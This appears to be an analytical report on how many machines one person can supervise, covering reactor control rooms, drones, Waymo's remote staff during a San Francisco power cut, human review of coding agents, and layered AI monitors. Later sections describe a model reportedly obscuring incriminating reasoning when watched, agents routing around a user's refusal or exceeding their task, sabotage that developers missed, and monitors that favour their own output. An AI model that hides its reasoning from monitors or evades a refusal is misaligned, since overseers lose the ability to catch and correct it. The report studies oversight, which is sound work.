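In May 2019, two three-person crews went through three new scenarios in a simulator of the 12-reactor control room. In one, a reactor's core suffered damage whatever the crew did. Another combined a severe event on one reactor with further problems on a second. The third was a common-cause event that affected all the reactors at once, and the crew had to work through the shutdown procedure for each one.

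NuScale measured whether the crews finished their tasks in time, how heavy they felt the workload was, and how well they understood the state of the plant. It measured workload with NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate their own effort and strain from 0 to 100, and understanding with questionnaires given to the operators at set points in each scenario.

The crews met every time limit. One crew left an administrative task unfinished, but it had no deadline and the crew had put it aside to deal with a reactor. Average workload scores for each position ranged from 10 to 28. The highest single score was 80, a frustration rating from a supervisor in a scenario where the crew could not succeed. Questionnaire scores ranged from 90% to 100%.

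Six successful runs are weak statistical evidence, though. A crew with a 39% chance of failing each run would still pass six in a row about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.39)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.05

The same people had also passed the 2016 scenarios in practice, which helps a little. But they knew they were being tested and must have expected something to go wrong. Bainbridge worried about operators who have watched a process run normally for months. An afternoon in a simulator can't reproduce that, and a low workload score doesn't show that operators would stay alert when bored.

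### Why three operators may be enough

The reactor design is the stronger part of the case. Operators don't have to do anything in any accident that the plant must by law be able to withstand. For much less likely accidents, in which several safety systems fail, the analysis relies on only two human actions. Both add water to the reactor or to the vessel around it, and one person can do either from the control room. In the most demanding case, the crew has about 90 minutes to act.

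The NRC made these features conditions of its approval. A plant that uses the plan must also keep displays that monitor the main safety functions and link alarms directly to the written response. Other staff handle refuelling, firefighting and calls to outside agencies. A company that copied the ratio but also gave its operators these duties would have to reassess their workload.

Ninety minutes is plenty of time only if operators know what to do. At Toledo, 83 minutes passed before an operator closed the valve that was feeding the overflow. NuScale's operators would have a clear signal and a procedure one click away, which would serve them well in accidents that somebody has foreseen. In any other accident, they would rely on their own judgement and on whoever they could reach by telephone.

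The simulator represented 50-megawatt reactors. NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the same staffing plan among the approved reports for a newer design. The plan applies to the new reactors only if they still require so little operator action, because a more powerful reactor could leave operators less time to act or require additional actions.

### Drones and the case-by-case approach

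The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most commercial drones under Part 107, which bars a pilot from flying more than one drone at a time without a waiver (section 107.35). Most flights beyond the pilot's line of sight also need an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. A delivery business that wants one person to supervise several distant drones therefore needs both waivers. Some companies operate under Part 135, the rules for charter airlines, and the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with Part 135 certificates.

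These arrangements have no standard number of drones per pilot. According to AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch* (2026), an operation under today's waivers runs a handful of simultaneous flights, and new rules could raise this to 100 or 200. These figures are for a whole operation, which may employ several people to watch the drones.

The FAA sent the final version of the new rules, known as Part 108, for White House review on 10 July 2026 but had not yet published the text, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The earlier proposal created flight coordinators, who have tactical oversight of the aircraft and, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, can monitor several at once. They would give high-level commands and leave the flying to the software. They would need training but no pilot's certificate, according to Crowell & Moring's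 *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. The proposal didn't set a general ratio either. The FAA would judge each request to fly multiple drones individually, as Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports.

To stay below 70% utilisation, a coordinator supervising 100 drones can spend only 25 seconds an hour on each, compared with more than eight minutes when supervising five. At the 82 seconds per problem that Cummings and Mitchell measured, each of the 100 drones could need help only about once every three and a quarter hours. Since no coordinator will become 20 times faster, going from five drones to 100 depends almost entirely on better drones.

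Judging requests individually makes sense when drones differ so much, but it leaves outsiders without a published test like NuScale's. An application should at least show what happens when the whole fleet needs help at once. A drone can't wait in the air indefinitely, because its battery runs down. A sudden storm could force every drone in a city to land within minutes, and the company would need enough safe landing places for all of them even if the coordinator responded to none.

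### Remote staff who answer questions

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked companies with driverless vehicles how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can send guidance to a truck but cannot drive it. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck has to do something safe by itself, such as pull off the motorway.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per person. The number of cars on the road per person is lower, since some are always charging or parked, and Waymo treats the exact ratio as confidential. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,000 by October and that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At the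 February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 people on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because the number of help requests per mile keeps falling.

These people don't watch the cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a question to a shared pool. Software assigns the question to an available staff member with the right training, who might suggest a path around the obstacle. The car decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the person returns to the pool. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an answer arrives.

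Waymo's arrangement is not supervision by the tests set out earlier, because nobody can notice a mistake that the car itself has not detected. If a car misreads a junction without detecting the error, it won't send a question. Waymo therefore justifies the arrangement by its cars' driving record. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers in the same areas. That is good evidence that the cars rarely need anyone to notice a mistake, but it doesn't justify using the same ratio for AI agents that have no such record.

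The workload looks manageable on an ordinary day. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 34 an hour for each person on duty. At 70% utilisation, staff can spend 74 seconds on each ride, enough to answer seven ten-second questions. Nobody outside the company can check whether the cars need more help than that. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that replied disclosed how often their remote staff step in.

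Remote driving would greatly reduce the number of cars one person can supervise, because someone who is steering one car can't answer questions from 42 others. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

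*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times, nearly twice per car on average. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve it, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

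One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way when firefighters reached the substation. Stalled cars also held up public transport at least seven times. The city thinks its records miss many incidents because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

The remote team's average workload can't explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a 20-second question, and all of them had come within four hours, answering them would have taken 39 hours of work. Seventy people have 280 working hours in that time, so they would have been busy only 14% of the time.

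A burst of questions can cause long waits. If all 829 cars had asked at the same moment, and all 70 people had been free to answer at 20 seconds per question, the last car would have waited almost four minutes. Answering every car within two minutes would have taken 138 people. The real burst was presumably less extreme, but far fewer than 70 people may have been available, since the team serves every city and each person can take only the types of question they have trained for. Some questions also probably took much longer than 20 seconds, because a car stuck in a traffic jam needs more than a simple confirmation.

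The stalled cars may also have made the burst worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult when the system handles each car's question separately, because a staff member who sees one question at a time can answer 20 correctly without noticing that all 20 cars are in the same line of traffic. The operators at Toledo similarly dealt with each overfull vessel in turn.

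### A second queue

The emergency services' hotline to Waymo failed at the same time. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

A hotline is meant to be the backup when a car doesn't move by itself. The power cut both stalled the cars and caused the calls about them, so the hotline was least available when the city needed it. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes during an emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

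Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, more than three and a half hours after firefighters had found one of its cars in their way at the substation. Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, when cars still had to get off the streets. The overload seems to have built up gradually. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped with the early stages and that requests for remote checks increased towards the evening.

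A gradual build-up leaves time to act. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its reply to the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they are overloaded, it can bring in more staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. Under a rule like that, a long queue could have triggered a suspension much earlier in the afternoon. The suspension would have to start early, though, because taking a car out of service doesn't remove it from the street.

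### Fewer questions or more people?

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure." He is right that the company kept too many cars on the road for too long, but the cars' design also contributed. They were designed to ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but with hundreds of cars in a large one, they helped cause the jam.

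Waymo responded mainly by changing the cars. They now receive information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritize urgent problems, but it would not disclose when it would increase its capacity to respond. Reducing the number of questions from the cars is probably the better remedy, since a team large enough for the worst hour of the year would have almost nothing to do the rest of the time. However, this lowers the risk of a backlog of requests by adding risk at the junction. If some of those confirmations had been preventing bad decisions, the cars will now make those decisions alone.

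The power cut also shows that a safe state for one machine may not be safe for a fleet. A single car that stops and waits is a nuisance, but hundreds stopping at once can block the streets that ambulances need. NuScale's reactors avoid this problem because shutting one down doesn't interfere with shutting down the next. AI agents could resemble either the cars or the reactors. If a login service fails and 30 agents stop before they have changed anything, their overseer can deal with them one by one. If they stop halfway through changes to a shared database, each one may prevent the others from finishing.

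Koopman also argues, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. The city wants companies to write emergency plans that fit the size of their fleets and to test them in joint exercises. NuScale had to pass a similar test before its approval, in which a single event hit all the reactors at once. Operators learn very little about a high ratio from an average day, because the machines rarely need help. The ratio first becomes a problem when they all need help at once, so that is the condition to test before adding more machines.

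## How well do people supervise AI agents now?

Nobody seems to have tested people who supervise AI agents the way NuScale tested its crews, with a whole fleet having problems at once. The most direct evidence is about one person supervising one coding agent. Anthropic published it in August 2026 to explain why an automated check would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

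Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. Allowing it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

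The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check, a classifier that reads each proposed action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

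Missing 86% is far worse than the nuclear handbook's estimate of 25% for an operator facing more than 40 alarms. But the jobs differ, because an alarm is supposed to mean that something is wrong, while most approval prompts concern harmless commands. Real users approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% reported in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That rate alone doesn't show that they review badly, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one command in 100 deserved refusal.

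Reluctance to refuse could explain part of the testers' result. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the same rate at which real users refuse prompts of any kind. At that rate, a reviewer as perceptive as the one in the earlier signal-detection example, whose suspicion scores averaged 0 for harmless actions and 2 for harmful ones, would catch about 55% of the dangerous commands, but the testers caught 13.6%. After 50 prompts, they caught only 5%, barely above the 3% of all prompts that real users refuse, so most of them were probably not reading by then.

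More agents would presumably make this worse. An agent that asks before each of 200 actions an hour produces 50 prompts in 15 minutes, and four such agents produce 50 in less than four minutes. This assumes that people tire because of the number of prompts and not just the length of the session, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

The artificial setting could have pushed the result either way. The test environment held nothing the testers would miss, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a developer whose own database is at stake. But they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. With more than a thousand testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points in either direction. The decline within sessions is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command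 late in a session, or whether the people who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was defending a change to its own product and sells the work that agents do when they don't have to stop and ask. In an earlier, more reserved post, it conceded that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment with testers doesn't contradict this, because it measured what people typically do, not what a careful person could do.

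Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. Among those with the automated check, 2.4% did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode. If people with the most to lose prefer to approve actions themselves, manual approval will look worse than it is.

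### What a prompt lets people see

The prompts are partly to blame. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a comparison of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative form. Prompts for file edits often show the old and new text side by side, which helps the reader judge the change.

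A user who approves an agent's command may not see everything it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows all the code inside the script to run. The paper analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

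The two problems make each other worse, because people who can't tell what a prompt means have little reason to keep reading prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission design with 16 participants, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. The sample is small, but Anthropic found similar behavior among its own users. As of June 2026, 62% had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The overseer's approval rate is meaningless in those sessions because the agent never asks for permission.

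*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic figures showing that a sandbox, a walled-off environment where commands can run without approval, cuts the number of approval prompts by 84%, for example from 200 an hour to 32. That greatly eases the overseer's workload, but the testers let through five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Fewer prompts can therefore keep people from missing even more dangerous commands later in a session, but still leave most of the problem unsolved.

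When a user refuses a command, agents usually look for another way to reach their goal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. This helps if the agent can finish without the file it asked for, but not if the user objected to what it was trying to do. An overseer who blocks a deletion may then have to recognise a different command that would have the same effect. Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked, which no permission prompt would reveal.

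### Is three the limit?

A popular claim that people can manage about three AI tools comes from a survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) reports that the survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies linked heavy use or constant monitoring of AI to mental fatigue, more errors and a stronger wish to quit. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced this fatigue. Those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents.

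The three-tool figure counts tools, not agents. Fortune (2026) reports that people with up to three tools said AI had made them more productive, while self-reported productivity dropped sharply among those with four or more. Someone who uses a chatbot, a meeting transcriber and an image generator has three tools and may have no agents, while a developer can run 20 agents with one tool. Marketers reported the highest rate of fatigue, about 25% according to Search Engine Journal, and most marketers presumably don't run many agents.

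People also answered the survey only once, in January 2026, and judged their own productivity. Workers who were already overloaded may have tried more tools in the hope of catching up. To find out whether a fourth tool causes the drop, researchers would have to give people different numbers of tools and measure what they get done.

A newsletter post, *AI Brain Fry*, goes beyond the result by warning that engineers who use "5, 10 or more agents" are probably producing much worse work. It cites no study of engineers with that many agents. It also puts the output from four hours of managing an agent at 168 hours. That is just the number of hours in a week, and neither it nor the agent count is a sound basis for a staffing plan.

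The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed also tended to settle on three agents, although the most that each had run at once ranged from three to eight. One developer also handed small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. The developers' figure of three isn't comparable to the three in the BCG survey, because the two count different things. The developers chose the number themselves, so it reflects what they found comfortable and useful rather than how many agents they could supervise before they missed something.

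The developers most reliably missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that most urgently needed their attention. Before the later trial began, 11 of its 16 developers said they had missed changes in an agent's status, 15 said they had trouble working out why an agent had made its decisions, and 10 said they were unsure when to step in.

No published study seems to have assigned people different numbers of language-model agents and counted how many faults each person caught. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a broad survey, concludes that the right threshold for human involvement is unknown, especially for people who supervise many agents at once. Anyone who quotes a limit on how many AI agents one person can supervise today is therefore extrapolating from other machines or from what developers find comfortable.

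### Does practice make a better overseer?

People change how they supervise as they gain experience. The technology news site The Decoder reports Anthropic data from early 2026 in which new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does after one instruction), compared with 5% for beginners.

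This looks like a move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. It could be a sensible use of attention, since experienced users know better which tasks can go wrong. But people interrupt agents for many reasons, including to add something they forgot to mention, and the data don't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions stopped. It is also easier to interrupt an agent when you are watching only one than when you are watching ten.

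Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect people to get worse at supervising agents with practice, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who can't keep up with an agent's output save effort with rules of thumb, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As agents do more of the work, users get less practice in the skills they need to judge it.

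This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, and like her paper it relies on other people's experiments. Shen and Tamkin ran some of the most relevant ones, randomised experiments with developers learning a new programming library. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI use impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. This is good evidence that people learn less when an agent does the work, but weaker evidence that experts lose what they already know.

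I think the rise in interruptions is only weak evidence against Mitchell and colleagues, even though overseers whose judgement was fading might be expected to step in less.

People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more capable from the start, and someone who approves fewer actions before they run has more actions left to interrupt.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, which Passi and Singh wrote for the research institute Data & Society, describes careful supervision in a computational biology laboratory. They observed scientists there comparing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists prepare repeatable tasks, let the agents run without watching them, and then review the results and logs. Some agents appeared to have finished a task, but a closer check showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

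These scientists are unusually well placed to find such faults, because they know the field, wrote the tasks and have time set aside for checking. A person with thirty agents and a deadline has few of these advantages. Passi and Singh warn that such overseers become "moral crumple zones," people who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. They also think reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users grow complacent. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

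Developers in another study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), put in much of their effort before the agent started. They restricted what it could use and gave it background on the project, but still felt they had little control over how it worked. Some therefore kept agents in a sandbox, where a mistake would do less damage even if no one noticed it.

### Three times the code, the same amount of attention

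Code review provides the best record of what happens when agents produce more than people can check. Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reads before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

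| | Before the goal | April 2026 or latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled, but the amount of careful review per person hardly changed. The share of pull requests that drew a written comment fell from 39% to 21% while the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so the total with comments rose by a factor of 1.67. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so that total rose only about 11% per reviewer. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% of the larger total.

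Studies of code review have found that the hardest part is understanding what a change does to the rest of the system. This takes much longer than reading the lines, so reading speed is not the main obstacle. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. The median pull request at the company was 61 lines, which takes at most about three minutes to read. At that length, reading 44 of them takes a little over two hours a month, though some changes are far longer than the median.

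Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects and found that the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on work with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other work. Multiplying the two changes gives roughly as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is approximate because the comment rates cover only pull requests that a person reviewed.

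The accounts most like one person running many agents got the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. By the end of the study period, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, compared with about 80% of those from other users where no AI was detected. Part of this gap is probably harmless, since automated accounts often make routine updates, and people reviewed only about half of such work even in early 2024. But 300 a quarter is less than five per working day. The average developer at He's company already produces about 133 a quarter and would pass that threshold if their output slightly more than doubled again.

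Reviewers now use AI to cope with the volume of pull requests. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13% used it to decide which pull requests to review first. 89% checked whether the AI reviewer's comments were valid. Tony Garcia, a security chief interviewed in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, says that a system like his can produce dozens of pull requests a day and that people eventually approve them just to get them done. His remark that "maybe 99%" of AI output is fine is a guess, not a measured rate.

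### Do people review well when there is something to read?

A more hopeful interpretation is that people ignore prompts because prompts are rarely worth reading, and save their attention for things that are. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of approval prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to Anthropic, so they are clearly not approving everything by reflex. The agent presents a plan in ordinary language before it starts work, and the user knows what the result should be.

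But people reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different design, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a dangerous step. Nobody seems to have planted harmful steps in plans and counted how many people notice them. Even a thorough review has limits, because the agent can depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. If the PocketOS agent had proposed fixing the credential mismatch, a careful reader would have had no reason to object.

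The study by He and colleagues also offers some support for the hopeful view. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, declined slightly even though there was less human review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also drew about 9% more human comments than others, after the researchers accounted for author, month and size. Perhaps reviewers skipped the changes that didn't need review.

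A steady revert rate is weak evidence of good supervision, though. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, so less review could also mean that fewer faults are found. Automated review expanded over the same period and may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and maintenance problems, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Rare, serious faults, the kind an overseer is there to stop, would barely affect the revert rate.

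Long and colleagues cite a more direct test, a study of more than 100 developers who worked with coding agents, some of whose code contained deliberate sabotage. Although the developers could read the actual code, which is far more informative than a one-line command, 94% failed to detect the sabotage. Two-thirds of these failures happened mainly because the developers had barely reviewed the code. Explicit warnings from a monitor helped, but 56% of the developers who received them still accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

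## Can AI monitors do part of the watching?

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads other agents' work and flags what a person should see. The large AI developers already use monitors on their own agents because no staff could read everything the agents do. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

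### From a full record to a short queue

The monitor uses a record of what the agent saw and did, including its commands, their results and often its written reasoning. A language model compares the record with a description of unwanted behaviour and assigns a severity. Records below a set severity are not passed on. The rest go to a person, sometimes after a second automated check, who decides whether the problem is real and what to do about it.

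OpenAI described a system of this kind for its internal coding agents in March 2026. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of the company's strongest models at the time. It read the full record, and the more severe cases went to people within 30 minutes. A delay of that length is short enough to catch an agent that has been working around a restriction for hours, but too long to stop one that deletes a database in nine seconds.

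OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later monitor that follows a long-running agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session during the work. It then alerts the user, who reviews the actions and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false. Following the whole sequence matters because each step can look acceptable even when the result is not. For example, each of the PocketOS agent's steps might have looked reasonable on its own.

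By October the company had added more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first layer is activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals instead of its text. The other three are a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Layers let a company run a check that takes little compute on every record and save the heavier checks for records that already look suspicious.

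### About seven alerts a day

In its March account, OpenAI reported that the monitor had read tens of millions of records over five months. It had sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. Five months is about 152 days, so people received

1,000 / 152 ≈ 6.6 alerts a day

If the total was between 10 million and 100 million records, the alert rate was 10 to 100 per million. Pistillo and colleagues give this rate as 0.001% to 0.01%.

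Without the monitor, people would have had to read 66,000 to 660,000 records each day. At three minutes per record, this would take about 400 to 4,100 people working eight-hour days. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, one person could handle all 6.6 alerts in under three and a half hours.

Anthropic's filter is even more selective. Its monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. After automated filtering and summarising, roughly 50 are left for people to read.

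| | OpenAI, March 2026 report | Anthropic, 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Records per week | About 0.5 to 5 million | About 50 to 100 million |
| Read by people per week | About 46 | About 50 |
| Read by people per million records | 10 to 100 | 0.5 to 1 |

The two companies may define a record differently, so the last row is only a rough comparison. The similar weekly totals could be a coincidence. But a company can always set its filter to produce as many alerts as its reviewers have time for, and then the number of alerts reflects the reviewers' available time more than the agents' behavior.

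### The monitor's misses become the limit

When a person reads everything, the size of the fleet depends on that person's time. With a monitor, a company can double its fleet and keep the same queue by sending on only the more severe cases. The limit is then the number of harmful records that nobody sees. If *N* is the number of records, *p* the share that are harmful and *h* the share of harmful ones that the monitor sends to a person, the expected number that reach nobody is

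*M* = *Np*(1 − *h*)

Suppose one record in 100,000 is seriously harmful and the monitor passes 90% of those to a human reviewer. Out of ten million records, 100 would be harmful and the monitor would miss ten. A company that could tolerate one such miss a month could let its agents produce a million records in that time. If the monitor caught 99%, the company could allow ten million. Hiring a second reviewer wouldn't raise either limit, though it might reduce the errors people make with the alerts they receive.

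Extra layers of automated checks reduce false alarms, but each one can also discard a real problem. If a record must be flagged by four checks in a row to reach a person, and each check independently flags 95% of the harmful records it receives, only 81% of harmful records reach a person (0.95<sup>4</sup>). A company that publishes only its first layer's catch rate could therefore make the whole system look better than it is.

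People can still become the bottleneck in a bad week. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Anthropic's people read 50 cases a week, and at that rate even 10,000 would take almost four years. They could read more than 50, and companies can reassign staff in an emergency. But according to Reid and colleagues, one way systems of many agents fail is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene. A monitor doesn't prevent this if it finds a thousand real problems at once.

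### Good agents or a blind monitor?

Five months without a top-level alert may mean that the agents did nothing terrible, or that they did something terrible that the monitor could not recognise. The operators in the 2003 blackout faced the same uncertainty when their alarms stopped.

The earlier signal-detection example shows roughly how good a monitor must be to produce so few alerts. If people receive at most 100 alerts per million records, at most about 0.01% of harmless records reach them by mistake. The detector in the base-rate example wrongly flagged 2%, or 200 times as many. In the signal-detection example, harmless actions had an average suspicion score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 0.01% of harmless actions, the reviewer in that example would catch about 4% of harmful ones. Catching 90% at that threshold would require harmful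 actions to have an average score of 5.

A strong language model that reads the whole record may well be that discriminating, at least for blatant cases. Later layers can also look up facts the first one didn't have, which further separates harmless cases from harmful ones. But the small number of alerts doesn't prove any of this, because a poor monitor with a strict threshold would produce just as few.

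OpenAI's newer models make the question more pressing. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning it keeps more reliably to what people want and permit. But the news site Transformer reports that Astra can also manipulate its written reasoning to hide incriminating information, and seems more likely to do so when there are signs that someone is watching. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on that reasoning. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at the company, said that being able to monitor it "has no good substitute now."

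Some of the missing flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. One way to check would be to count only the flags based on actions, such as deleting a file or sending a command to the wrong server, because actions are recorded whatever the model writes about them. If those flags also fell by half, better behaviour would be the more likely explanation.

### When monitor and agent are alike

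A company usually wants its best model as the monitor, because a weaker one may not understand what the agents are doing. But that model often runs the agents too, so the monitor and the agents may share weaknesses.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested one such weakness. They asked ten language models to rate the correctness or risk of the same action in two settings. The action appeared either in a fresh conversation as something to review, or as the model's own earlier output, with the rating requested in a follow-up question. Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own output.

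The effect was sometimes large. In one test, hidden instructions in a software project led the models to write insecure code. A monitor was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as the monitor's own work. In a simulation of an office assistant that leaked confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked in a fresh conversation, but 0 when asked as a follow-up. The opposite also happened, but a fifth to a tenth as often.

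When models rated ordinary bug fixes in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working fix got a better rating than a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in a follow-up, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and the bias was much weaker or absent for another model's work. A company can therefore avoid much of this problem by giving the record to a monitor in a fresh conversation, even if the monitor and the agent are the same model. The models in the study are now more than a year old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but a fresh conversation is easy to start.

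A monitor doesn't help if it makes the same mistake as the agent for the same reason. If an agent wrongly concludes that a storage volume holds only test data, a second copy of the model that reads the same record may reach the same conclusion. Khullar and colleagues did not test this, and a monitor does have the advantage of looking for problems instead of trying to finish a task. Giving the monitor information the agent lacked, such as a list of the volumes that hold live data, would be safer still.

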